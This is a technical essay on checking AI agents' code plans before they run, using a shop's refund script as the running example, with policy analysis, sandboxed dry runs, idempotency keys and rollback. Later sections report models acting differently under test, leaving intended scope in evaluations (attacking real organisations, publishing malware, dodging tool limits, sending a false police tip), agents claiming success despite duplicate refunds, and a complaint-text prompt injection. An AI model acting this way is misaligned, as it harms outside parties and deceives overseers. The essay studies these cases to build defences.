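AWS made policy checks generally available in March 2026 in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The agent calls its tools through a gateway, which checks each call against the shop's policies before passing it on. Brooker (2026) argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that such a check has to be outside the agent, where no prompt injection can switch it off.

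AgentCore therefore checks the agent at each call and analyses only the policies before the plan runs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits refunds only if a customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". The analysis reports that this rule permits nothing, because no customer can have two tiers. It can also detect rules that permit everything, rules that cancel each other out, and changes that permit more than before.

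Developers can describe a rule in English and have a model translate it into Cedar. AWS claims that its analysis "significantly improves the accuracy" of these translations, but gives no figures. A rule can also pass the analysis and still be wrong. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement limits refunds to 500 dollars or less, but the rule requires `amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly 500. Because the rule permits some requests and refuses others, the error is visible only when someone compares the rule with the requirement.

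Another AWS tool, Rex, works with something closer to a code plan. According to AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, it runs an agent's script together with a Cedar policy. The script has no direct access to the computer, and Rex checks each operation against the policy just before carrying it out. Rex doesn't check the script in advance either.

The academic paper *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It presents a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. The response can be to ask the user for confirmation, which suits a shop that wants a person to approve large refunds. All these systems check structured calls or events. This is safer than matching the text of commands, because text-matching rules have missed a forbidden command joined to a permitted one with `&&`.

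### Comparing the refund script with the policy

The shop can add the missing check before the run. The question is whether the plan could make any call that the policy forbids. Zelkova compares two policies in the same way, and here the plan takes the place of the first policy.

Symbolic execution of the refund script, with the lower limit of zero added, gives the range of possible refunds. The script never asks for approval. Together with the Cedar rule, this gives:

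```
plan:    0 <= amount <= 200  AND  NOT approved
policy:  amount >= 0  AND  (amount <= 150 OR approved)
search:  plan AND NOT policy
```

Only unapproved refunds above 150 and up to 200 euros satisfy the constraints, so the solver might return a refund of 151 euros, which gives the agent an exact case to fix.

The agent could simply replace 200 with 150 in the script. The plan would then pass, but customers owed 180 euros would get nothing and nobody would be told. A better repair sets these charges aside:

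```python
needs_approval = []
for charge in duplicates[:500]:
    if 0 <= charge.amount <= 150:
        refund(charge_id=charge.id, amount=charge.amount)
        # send the email as before
    elif 150 < charge.amount <= 200:
        needs_approval.append(charge)
```

The first line of the constraints changes to `0 <= amount <= 150`. No amount can now satisfy the plan and break the policy, so the solver finds no counterexample. A person can review the charges in `needs_approval`, and a second plan can refund the ones they approve.

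Without this check, the gateway would still block the refund of 151 euros, but the error could leave the run half finished.

AWS offers an open-source tool that compares Cedar policies. The shop could write a narrow policy that permits only the calls in the plan, then use the tool to test whether that policy permits anything the shop's own policy doesn't. The narrow policy might not match the script, especially if the agent wrote the policy. To guard against this, the shop can have the gateway enforce the narrow policy during the run. A mismatch would then block some of the script's calls, but it couldn't let a forbidden refund through.

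### When permitted calls add up to harm

An access policy sets rules for single requests, but the harm in a plan may come from a combination of requests. Like the refund script's signature, a policy that permits listing charges and sending emails doesn't stop a plan from leaking every customer's data by emailing the whole list to a stranger.

Refunds can also add up, for example when one customer receives three refunds of 150 euros each. Brooker names "only one refund can be issued per order" as a rule that a gateway could enforce, but the Cedar policy in the essay limits only the user and the amount. To enforce the rule in Cedar, the shop would have to send the order's refund history with each request.

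*Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), HKU SPACE's reprint of an AWS post, also describes an agent that looks up a customer's account, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. Another agent approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls. It can require that a certain call has already happened, count calls, or add up amounts. For the leak, an obvious rule would forbid emails to outsiders once the agent has listed charges, but that would also block the refund script. A narrower rule could permit an email only to a customer who has just received a refund. If the shop's `refund` tool returned the customer's address, the rule might look like this, following the pattern in AWS's *Temporal policies*:

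```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"send_email", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.customer_email: context.input.to
  }
};
```

This blocks the email to the stranger. It doesn't stop the script from sending one customer a message that contains everyone else's charges, because the rule compares the fields of calls and doesn't track the data inside them. Information-flow labels, as in SPA, are better suited to preventing that kind of leak.

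History-based rules can also fail when calls overlap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit on total transfers that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

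In AgentCore, the history covers only one session, and the software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. If the agent could start a new session, it could reset every limit, so the shop should not let the agent control the identifier. A rule can look back at most 24 hours, which is too short for a monthly limit per customer. Changing one of these rules also ends the sessions in progress, which could leave a refund run half finished.

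The biggest drawback is that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on rules that depend on history. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The shop could enforce a limit on each customer's total during a run, but it couldn't use these tools to check the rule for mistakes beforehand.

A code plan partly makes up for this because its text contains the sequence of calls, so symbolic execution can show, before any money moves, that a customer could receive too much. But checking one plan can't account for another plan that refunds the same customer that afternoon. To enforce a limit across plans and sessions, the shop should keep a running total in its payment system and have `refund` reject any payment that would take the total over the limit.

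## Running the plan in a sandbox before the real run

Static analysis can show that no refund exceeds the shop's limit, but it doesn't list the customers who would get money. Dry execution does, though the list's reliability depends on how the shop sets up the trial.

### Setting up the trial

First, the shop isolates the script in a container or virtual machine with a time limit, no network connection, and no keys to the payment service or the mail server. Without the keys, the script can't refund anyone even if somebody has left a connection open by mistake. Before the trial, the shop should try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and run the script only if the attempt fails.

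Next, the shop replaces each tool with a stand-in that records the call:

```python
log = []

def list_charges(start, end):
    log.append(("list_charges", start, end))
    return test_charges

def refund(charge_id, amount):
    log.append(("refund", charge_id, amount))
    return "ok"

def send_email(to, subject, body):
    log.append(("send_email", to, subject, body))
```

A script in unrestricted Python could edit a log kept in its own process. The stand-ins and the log should therefore be kept in a separate process, to which the script can only send requests.

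The shop also has to keep the time and any random numbers the same in the trial and the real run. A script that looks up "last month" lists November's charges in a December trial, but December's if someone approves it in January. Python can also go through a set of strings in a different order on each run. If a script looped over a set of customer numbers stored as strings and stopped after 500, different customers could get refunds each time. The refund script only looks things up in its set, so the order doesn't matter. To find such problems, the shop can run the trial several times on the same data and compare the logs.

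Finally, a program compares the log with what the plan declared. The refund script's signature permits three tools, so a call to any other tool is a failure, as is any attempt to write a file or open a connection. The program also checks the number and size of the refunds, and that each email goes to the customer who was just refunded. An empty log would pass all these checks, so the shop should also record the trial's expected result, such as exactly one refund of 39 euros. If the script never calls one of its declared tools, either the plan doesn't need that tool or the test data didn't include a case that uses it.

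### What the stand-ins should return

Fixed replies, as in the code above, are the easiest to write. But the `refund` there always succeeds, so the trial can't show what happens when a refund fails. Fixed replies also reflect any mistakes the tester makes about the real service. If the tester wrongly believes that the payment service lists amounts in euros rather than cents, the made-up charges will contain the same error, and the trial won't reveal it.

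Recorded traffic from the real service has the right format, but it contains replies only to requests that someone has already made, and nobody has refunded charge `ch_1042` before. Simple recordings also don't change in response to the script's actions. If the script refunds a charge and then lists the charges again to check, the recording still shows the charge as it was before the refund.

A copy of the real system responds to the script's actions, but it may be out of date or accept refunds that a real bank would refuse. It may also keep some of the original's connections. If the copy includes real customer addresses and a working mail server, any emails the script sends will go to real customers.

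A language model can stand in for a tool that has no test version, using the tool's description to answer any request. But it might confirm a refund for a charge that doesn't exist, or forget an earlier refund. Success in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that the plan will work in the real run, though failures are still worth investigating.

For the refund plan, the shop can combine these methods. `list_charges` only reads data, so its stand-in can return a saved copy of the real November charges. The stand-in for `refund` can be a small program that records each refund and rejects any that would bring the total above what the customer paid. The log then lists the refunds that the real run would make, provided that the records don't change before then and every call succeeds. The shop can repeat the trial with one call set to fail partway through the script, to see which customers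 would be left without a refund or an email.

### Holding back changes to files

If a plan changes files, a reviewer can hold back the changes themselves. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, present `try`, a Linux command that does this for any program. For a script that should delete old reports, the output might look like this:

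```
try sh delete_old_reports.sh
./reports/2024-11.csv (deleted)
./reports/2025-11.csv (deleted)
./customers.csv (deleted)
Apply these changes? [y/i/N]
```

The script has run, but `customers.csv` still exists. `try` uses an *overlay file system*, which places a temporary layer over the real files. The script reads the real files through this layer, but its writes and deletions change only the layer. The user can then accept all, some or none of the changes. A second command can run on top of changes that haven't been accepted yet, so a reviewer can try several steps before deciding.

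`try` applies the recorded changes instead of running the script again, so the reviewer approves the actual result. But Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` for accidents and everyday mistakes, not for malicious programs that try to get around it. It also blocks the network only if the user requests it. If the shop ran the refund script under `try` with the real tools and an open network, the refunds would go out while any file changes waited for approval.

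*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) extends the idea to agents that try several solutions at once. Its file system, BranchFS, gives each attempt a *copy-on-write* branch, which shares the original files and stores only what the attempt changes, so creating a branch takes about the same time however many files there are. When the agent commits a branch, BranchFS applies all of its changes to the original files together and invalidates the competing branches. A team could have a reviewer make the commit instead. The design isolates only files and running processes, so, like `try`, it can't undo a sent email.

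The shop can get a similar benefit for emails by having `send_email` hold messages in an outbox until a person releases them.

### How many test cases are enough

A trial on the saved November charges covers the data for that one run. A script that runs every month also has to handle future charges, which may include kinds that weren't in the trial.

Suppose a script takes a branch on 1 percent of inputs. One random input misses the branch with probability 0.99, so 100 independent inputs all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In general, if a share *p* of inputs lead to the branch, *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

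| Share of inputs that take the branch | Chance that 100 inputs all miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

Each charge counts as a separate input if the branch depends on that charge alone, so one trial with 299 charges can be as good as 299 trials with one charge each. But the charges have to be independent. If they all come from one afternoon's sale, they may share the same features, which would make the real chance of missing the branch higher.

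A sandbox run can reach a branch without revealing a mistake in it. If the script had `amount < 200` where the shop wanted `amount <= 200`, only a charge of exactly 200 euros would expose the error, so the test data should include values at each limit and just beyond it.

### A fault that only an unusual record triggers

Suppose the shop also sells gift vouchers by phone, and these sales have no order number. In November, one customer buys two vouchers of 50 euros each:

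```python
Charge(id="ch_2001", customer_id="c_17", order_id=None, amount=50)
Charge(id="ch_2002", customer_id="c_17", order_id=None, amount=50)
```

Suppose a customer buys two vouchers for the same amount, and neither purchase has an order number. The refund script compares the customer, order number and amount, and all three match. It refunds the second voucher, which is within every limit, and emails the customer, "We charged you twice for order None". A trial with two ordinary duplicates, one of 39 euros and one of 240, doesn't reveal this fault, even though it runs every line of the script and takes both branches of every condition. If one customer in 1,000 makes such a purchase, a trial with 100 random customers misses the fault about 90 percent of the time.

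*Fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs, can find the fault if the generator is likely to produce matching records. With 10,000 possible customers and 20,000 possible amounts, two random records match on both only once in 200 million pairs. The shop should instead use three customers, three amounts and three order-number values, one of which is blank. Two records then have the same customer, the same amount and no order number with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/9, or 1 in 81. A list of 20 charges contains 190 pairs, so it includes more than two such pairs on average.

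The test also has to detect that the refund is wrong. For example, the generator can create the purchases first and then add a second charge for some of them. This produces a list of the true duplicates, which a program can compare with the refunds in the log.

Symbolic execution can find such records by treating the order number as an unknown that may be missing. If the shop adds the rule that every refunded charge must belong to an order, a solver can return two charges like the ones above. The agent can then change the script to set aside any charge without an order number so that a person can check it.

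### When the author can tell a trial from the real run

The coverage figures apply to the real run only if the script behaves the same way there as in the trial. An author who wants a harmful script to pass could write it to behave well whenever it appears to be in a test.

Suppose again that 10 of 1,010 plans are harmful. If a trial exposes nine of the ten and raises no false alarms, about one in 1,000 of the plans that pass is harmful. If all ten detect the trial and behave well in it, the share stays at about one in 100, so the shop learns nothing from a clean result.

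A fixed script has fewer ways to detect a trial than an agent that chooses each action as it goes. Without access to the clock, the network or details of the machine, the script can respond only to what the tools return, so it behaves the same way in the sandbox and the real run if the replies are the same. When the replies differ, any harmful behaviour that appears only in the real run must depend on something written in the script, and a reviewer can check the text for conditions that serve no business purpose. Realistic test data also makes the two runs harder to tell apart.

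Models can behave differently under test even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes an experiment in which a model misbehaved less when it stated it was in a test than when it stated the situation was real. A model might also write a better plan when a request looks like a test. A team that measures how often its agents write harmful plans should therefore use requests that resemble its real work.

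### Test runs that reached real systems

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In six of 141,006 runs, the models attacked and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

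Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Such incidents are harder to find afterwards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search missed a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

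Testers sometimes allow internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one such test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described less severe cases, some of them on US government agency websites. Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

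In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On 18 July the model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. Anthropic didn't discover this until 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it. A stand-in for the website would have recorded the form without sending it to the police.

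Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. The company has built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, but those tests don't show how well the tools would catch new kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

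A trial of a code plan needs the same containment as the agents in these cases, even though they were not running plans that someone had reviewed in advance. The refund trial can use saved charges and stand-ins for every tool, so the shop has no reason to connect it to the internet.

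## Handling calls to outside services and remote state

The refund script's text shows when it calls `refund` and with which arguments. The call's result depends on the payment service, whose code and data are not in the plan. `refund` is therefore an opaque call, and an analyser has to make assumptions about what it does.

The safest assumption is that an opaque call can return anything its declared type allows. If `list_charges` declares only that it returns a list of charges, the analyser has to consider an empty list, negative amounts and charges from 2019, even though the script asked for November's charges. The call may also change data elsewhere. Verifiers for smart contracts therefore *havoc* the data that unknown code might change, which means they discard everything they had established about it. *Unresolved Call Harness*, from the documentation for Certora's verifier, describes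 this as sound but coarse, because it often produces counterexamples that could never happen.

Suppose the script checks that the bank hasn't reversed a charge, then emails the customer, then makes the refund. After `send_email`, the analyser can't rule out that the charge has since been reversed, so it raises a false alarm. Somebody can prevent this by writing a description of `send_email` that specifies it doesn't affect charges. But Certora's *The Methods Block* warns that most such descriptions are unsound. If one is wrong, the analyser can pass a plan that breaks the rule.

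### What the call hides

The line `refund(id, amount)` doesn't show the service's code, which determines what happens to a negative amount or a repeated request. It also doesn't show the service's current data, such as whether another employee has already refunded the charge. The provider could later change the service, for example by deducting a fee from refunds starting next month, and the script would look the same.

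Finally, a refund can set off further actions. The payment service may send its own receipt, and the shop's warehouse system may treat any refund as a cancelled order. A customer who paid twice would then get one payment back and never receive the goods. A trial that uses stand-ins for these systems won't reveal such effects unless the shop already knew to include them.

### A timeout and a second refund

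Suppose the shop's service refunds customers by bank transfer and starts a new transfer for every request. The script requests a 39-euro refund for charge `ch_1042`. The service sends the money, but its reply gets lost, so the script gets only a timeout. It would get the same timeout if the request had never arrived. If the script tries again, the customer gets 78 euros, but if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing.

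The refund script contains no retry, but the library behind `refund` may retry automatically, and a reviewer of the script wouldn't see that.

An *idempotency key* solves the problem. It is a label that the client sends with a request and repeats with every retry:

```python
refund(charge_id=charge.id, amount=charge.amount,
       key=f"duplicate-refund-{charge.id}")
```

The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. The key must stay the same between attempts, so the shop's own `refund` tool should build it from the charge number.

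However, the payment company Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours in version 1 of its API, and it treats a request with a deleted key as new, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If a refund times out on Friday and an employee reruns the script on Monday, the customer could get the money twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises retrying only within the first 24 hours and, after that, finding out what happened before doing anything else.

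An agent that checks whether a refund went through before trying again can still issue it twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models with six simulated services, in 25,930 runs with faults such as lost replies. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56 percent of runs. The check found nothing, the model tried again, and both requests then took effect.

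No amount of checking can fix this, because a lost request and a slow one look the same until the slow one arrives. Any method that eventually retries after a lost request will also retry after a sufficiently slow one. Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's test with delays of up to two hours, agents with software that waited up to an hour before checking did everything exactly once in 84 percent of runs, and took 50 simulated minutes on average. With keys, they did so in 92 percent of runs and took about one minute.

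In a broader comparison, offering a key for every action reduced the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when retrying. Agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs with duplicates, so the shop should compare the payment records with the plan rather than rely on the agent's report.

### A charge that the bank has already reversed

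Suppose the shop also accepts SEPA direct debits, which take money straight from a customer's bank account, and `list_charges` includes them. For eight weeks, customers can have their bank reverse such a payment without giving a reason, according to Stripe's *SEPA Direct Debit payment disputes*.

On Monday, the trial shows a duplicate charge of 39 euros, and a manager approves the plan. On Tuesday, the customer notices the duplicate and has the bank reverse it. On Wednesday, the script runs and refunds the same 39 euros, so the customer has both payments back and has paid nothing for the order. The script fetches the charges again on Wednesday but doesn't check whether any have been reversed. The trial didn't reveal this flaw because the charge hadn't been reversed yet on Monday.

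This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault. A program or person checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. Attackers have long exploited such gaps, for example by swapping a file after a program has checked it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the problem in language-model agents. They took the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and involve no injected instructions, and named the set TOCTOU-Bench. By hand, they judged that 56 of the 66 could go wrong if data changed between two calls. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

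- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14 percent in the agent's.
- Fusing two tools into one, so that the model doesn't have to think between them, shortened the gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

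With all three, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three tasks, and the gap shrank by about 95 percent. These figures measure opportunities for a fault, not actual harm, and the model is now old.

A code plan gets much of the benefit of fused tools, since its steps run without model inference between them. But review adds a much longer gap, which can last for days.

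### Checking again, and letting approvals expire

The most direct remedy is to check the condition again at the moment of the call. If the script checks the charge's status and then calls `refund`, the status can still change in the short gap between the two. Ideally, the payment service does both in one step and rejects the refund if the status has changed.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the facts behind each approval and cancels the approval if one of them changes. For example, an agent is allowed to approve insurance claims below 5,000 dollars. It approves one for 4,800 dollars, but a new estimate of 7,200 dollars arrives before the payment, so the system holds the payment for a senior reviewer. In 42 scripted cases, the system identified 15 outdated approvals and stopped 14 of the actions that relied on them.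 It had to compensate for the other action afterwards. The cases show how the method works but not how often approvals become outdated in practice.

*Version pinning* extends this to the tools. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents a system in which an approval works only once and lapses if the target, the value or the software that connects to the service has changed. A shop can pin its own tools this way. It can often request a fixed version of a provider's interface too, but the provider can still change the code behind it.

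Approvals can also expire after a set time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate how long an approval will stay valid by dividing the distance to a limit by the recent rate of change. If the day's refund budget exceeds what the plan needs by 1,000 euros, and other plans use about 500 euros an hour, the approval is good for about two hours. In five simulated systems, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of correct approvals were wrong eight simulation steps later. With the estimate, this fell to between 0 and 1.8 percent, though the method also refuses some actions that would have been fine. The method suits gradual changes, but a bank reversal comes without warning, so refunds need a short fixed deadline and a check at the moment of the call.

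Even these can't prevent every double payment. Adyen, another payment company, warns that a bank may reverse a SEPA payment after the shop has refunded it. The shop could wait until the eight weeks are over, but most customers would object. Otherwise it has to accept some losses and limit them with a spending cap based on the trial. If the trial showed refunds of 4,100 euros in total, `refund` can stop the run at 4,500, far below the 100,000 that the script's own limits allow.

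### Undoing what a plan has done

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed relying less on advance review. It argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that produces it, so an agent should act first and a person should be able to undo the result. GoEX keeps a table of calls and the calls that reverse them. If a call has no entry, a language model suggests a reversing call, and GoEX records whether it worked. GoEX can also leave a database transaction open until the user accepts the changes, and it can use the version-control system Git for files.

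Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only the keys for that service. A request to send a Slack message therefore doesn't give access to the user's bank account. But this is too coarse for the shop, because a refund plan needs access to payments, and GoEX doesn't limit how much the plan pays out.

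Later systems borrow more from databases, where a *transaction* takes effect completely or not at all. An outside service usually can't take part in the shop's transaction, so these systems use *compensating actions*, which are new actions that make up for earlier ones. SagaLLM, for example, prepares them when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. *POLAR* (2026) objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has happened. A reviewer can require a code plan to include its recovery steps.

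Compensation can't always undo an earlier action. To take back a mistaken refund, the shop would have to charge the customer again, which may require consent, and the new charge could time out too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a record doesn't retract a message somebody has already received.

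*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone. It runs reversible actions immediately and undoes them if the plan fails. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until everything else has succeeded. In a test with 1,000 emails, it sent all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. On customer-service tasks in which each call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, agents using Atomix finished 57 percent cleanly, while six of the seven alternatives finished at most 7 percent. The seventh, which restores a saved state and replays the steps, did about as well as Atomix.

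The script also can't use the result of an action that is held back. If Atomix held back the refunds, `refund` would return only a note that the request was waiting, and the script could not send an email that needs the refund's receipt. Atomix also depends on someone labelling each tool correctly.

### What a tool's contract should state

Most of these remedies need a *contract* for each tool, which states what must be true before a call, what the call changes, and whether anyone can undo it. For `refund`, it might read:

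```
requires:  the charge is paid, and nobody has reversed or disputed it
           0 < amount <= the part of the charge not yet refunded
changes:   pays the amount to the customer and records the refund
           sends the customer a receipt
repeats:   the same key within 24 hours has no further effect
undo:      none
```

The analyser can rely on these statements instead of assuming that the call might do anything. It can also report that the script never checks the first requirement, which would have exposed the reversed charge before the run. Zhu and colleagues would also have the statements specify how long a request can be in transit, and whether the service checks permission when it accepts a request or when it carries it out. Otherwise, a refund could go out after the shop has withdrawn permission for it.

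*ToolGate* (2026) checks contracts of this kind at each call. *Contract2Tool* (2026) tries to infer them from evidence about how tools behave, but an inferred contract is only a guess until somebody confirms it.

### Who vouches for the contract

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A tool's provider can state whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it contacts the outside world. Nobody has to verify these statements, and as a post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns, "An untrusted server can lie." If a provider states nothing, then under the standard, clients should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and contacts the outside world. In a random sample from the official registry, *What a Random Draw from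 the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8 percent of tools lacked statements about these properties.

Tool descriptions are also often wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93 percent. A language model made the comparisons, so the figure is an estimate. Most often, the tool couldn't do something included in its description. Other tools had effects that their descriptions omitted. In one illustration, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Some mismatches may be deliberate, but they can also arise when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description.

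A false description makes every check that relies on it unreliable. If `refund` is wrongly described as safe to repeat, a verifier will pass a script that retries it after a timeout, and customers could be refunded twice.

The shop can vouch for tools it wrote once someone has compared each contract with the code. It has to rely on the payment provider's documentation, but it can test the important claims, for example by sending the same key twice in a test account. No one can vouch for a tool from an unknown developer until the shop has read the code and runs its own copy. If a contract turns out to be false, the shop should suspend every approved plan that uses the tool.

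### Sorting the calls in a plan

A reviewer can go through the plan and assign each call to the lowest row that fits:

| Kind of call | Example | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code the reviewer can read, without outside data | The search for duplicates | The interpreter |
| Reads outside data | `list_charges` | That it only reads, and that the data is correct and current |
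| Makes a change the shop can hold back or restore | `send_email` with an outbox | That holding back or restoring works |
| Makes a lasting change, but the service accepts keys and rejects outdated requests | `refund` with a key and a status check | The provider's guarantees, and whatever the change sets off |
| Makes a lasting change without these protections | A bank transfer without a key | Also that no request arrives twice and nothing has changed since approval |
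| Uses a tool whose contract nobody has checked | A tool from a public registry | Everything |

Automatic checks are usually enough for plans that stay within the first two rows, provided the plan shows its results only to people who may see the data. If the shop can hold a call back, a person needs to review it before release. Approval for protected lasting changes should have a deadline and a spending cap. A person should approve each unprotected lasting change right before it happens, and the shop should refuse calls to unchecked tools. If a plan has too many calls in the lower rows, improving the tools is often easier than improving the plan. For instance, adding a key and a status check to the bank transfer moves it up a row in every future plan.

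## Handling plans that call language models while they run

A *runtime model call* is a point in a plan where the script queries a language model during execution and the answer affects what follows. Such calls let a plan handle cases that no fixed rule covers, but they leave part of the plan undecided when the reviewer approves it. The shop can test what `refund` does with a repeated request and write the result into a contract, but nobody can write a similar contract for a model's answer to a question about text that hasn't arrived yet.

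### A refund that depends on a model's judgement

Suppose the shop also wants to refund customers whose complaints are justified, for example because a parcel arrived broken. Comparing order numbers can't settle that, so the agent replaces the test for duplicates with a question to a model:

```python
for complaint in complaints[:500]:
    charge = charges_by_id[complaint.charge_id]
    answer = ask_model("Is this complaint justified? Answer yes or no.",
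                       complaint.text)
    if answer == "yes" and 0 <= charge.amount <= 200:
        refund(charge_id=charge.id, amount=charge.amount)
```

The reviewer can still prove that the script makes at most 500 refunds of at most 200 euros each, but the script's text no longer determines who gets them. If *n* customers complain, the model can answer yes or no for each one, so the script could pay any of 2ⁿ sets of customers, including only those who lied. With 30 complaints, there are more than a billion possible sets.

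To check the limits on money, the shop can do one dry execution in which a stand-in for the model answers "yes" every time, instead of trying all these sets of answers. The log then shows the largest total the script could pay for those complaints. If the script did something harmful after a "no", such as closing the customer's account, the shop would need a second dry execution in which every answer is "no".

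A trial with the real model shows who would get money, but the model may answer differently in the real run. The shop can avoid this by splitting the plan into two scripts. The first asks the model about every complaint and produces a list of names and amounts, with no other effects. After a person checks the list, the second script refunds the charges on it without calling a model. This works whenever the questions don't depend on something the plan changes.

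The complaints also come from people who want money, and one of them might write "answer yes to this" in a complaint. Because the script asks about each complaint separately, that text can affect only the answer for that complaint. If the agent put all the complaints into one question to save money, a single customer could change the answers for all of them.

### Grading calls by what the answer decides

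Runtime model calls get harder to review from top to bottom in this table:

| What the answer decides | Example | What a reviewer can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| A label from a fixed list | Whether a complaint is justified | What the script does for each label |
| A free-text value | The explanation in an email | Who receives the text, but not what it contains |
| An argument to a dangerous call | The amount of a refund | The limits that the script or the tool enforces |
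| The next step | Which tool to use now, again and again until the complaint is settled | Which tools the model can choose, and how often |
| New code | A script for settling the complaint | The limits of the environment where the code will run |

A reviewer can't grade an answer by its form alone. A one-word answer looks like a label, but if the script calls the function with that name, the model is choosing the next step. A summary that only an employee reads is harmless, but it becomes dangerous if the script takes an email address from it. The reviewer therefore has to trace each answer to the last place where it has an effect.

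When the model chooses the next step, the possibilities multiply quickly. A model that picks one of three tools ten times in a row can produce 59,049 sequences, even before counting the arguments. An extreme case is a plan with a single line:

```python
agent("Refund every customer charged twice in November.", tools=all_tools)
```

The reviewer learns no more from this program than from the shop's original request, even though an interpreter runs it exactly as written and its task graph has no structural faults.

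### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

In systems such as CaMeL and SPA, the planner never reads untrusted text. A separate language model without tools reads it and answers questions about it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes this design formally and concludes that planted text can change only the values the plan uses.

Even that is enough to do harm in the complaint script, because the customer's text decides whether the refund happens, although the charge number and the amount both come from the payment service. Labels that followed only the data would not record this influence, but Girrens and Wang's labels also follow the script's conditions. Under a strict rule, SPA would reject the complaint script, and the shop would have to make an exception for this decision.

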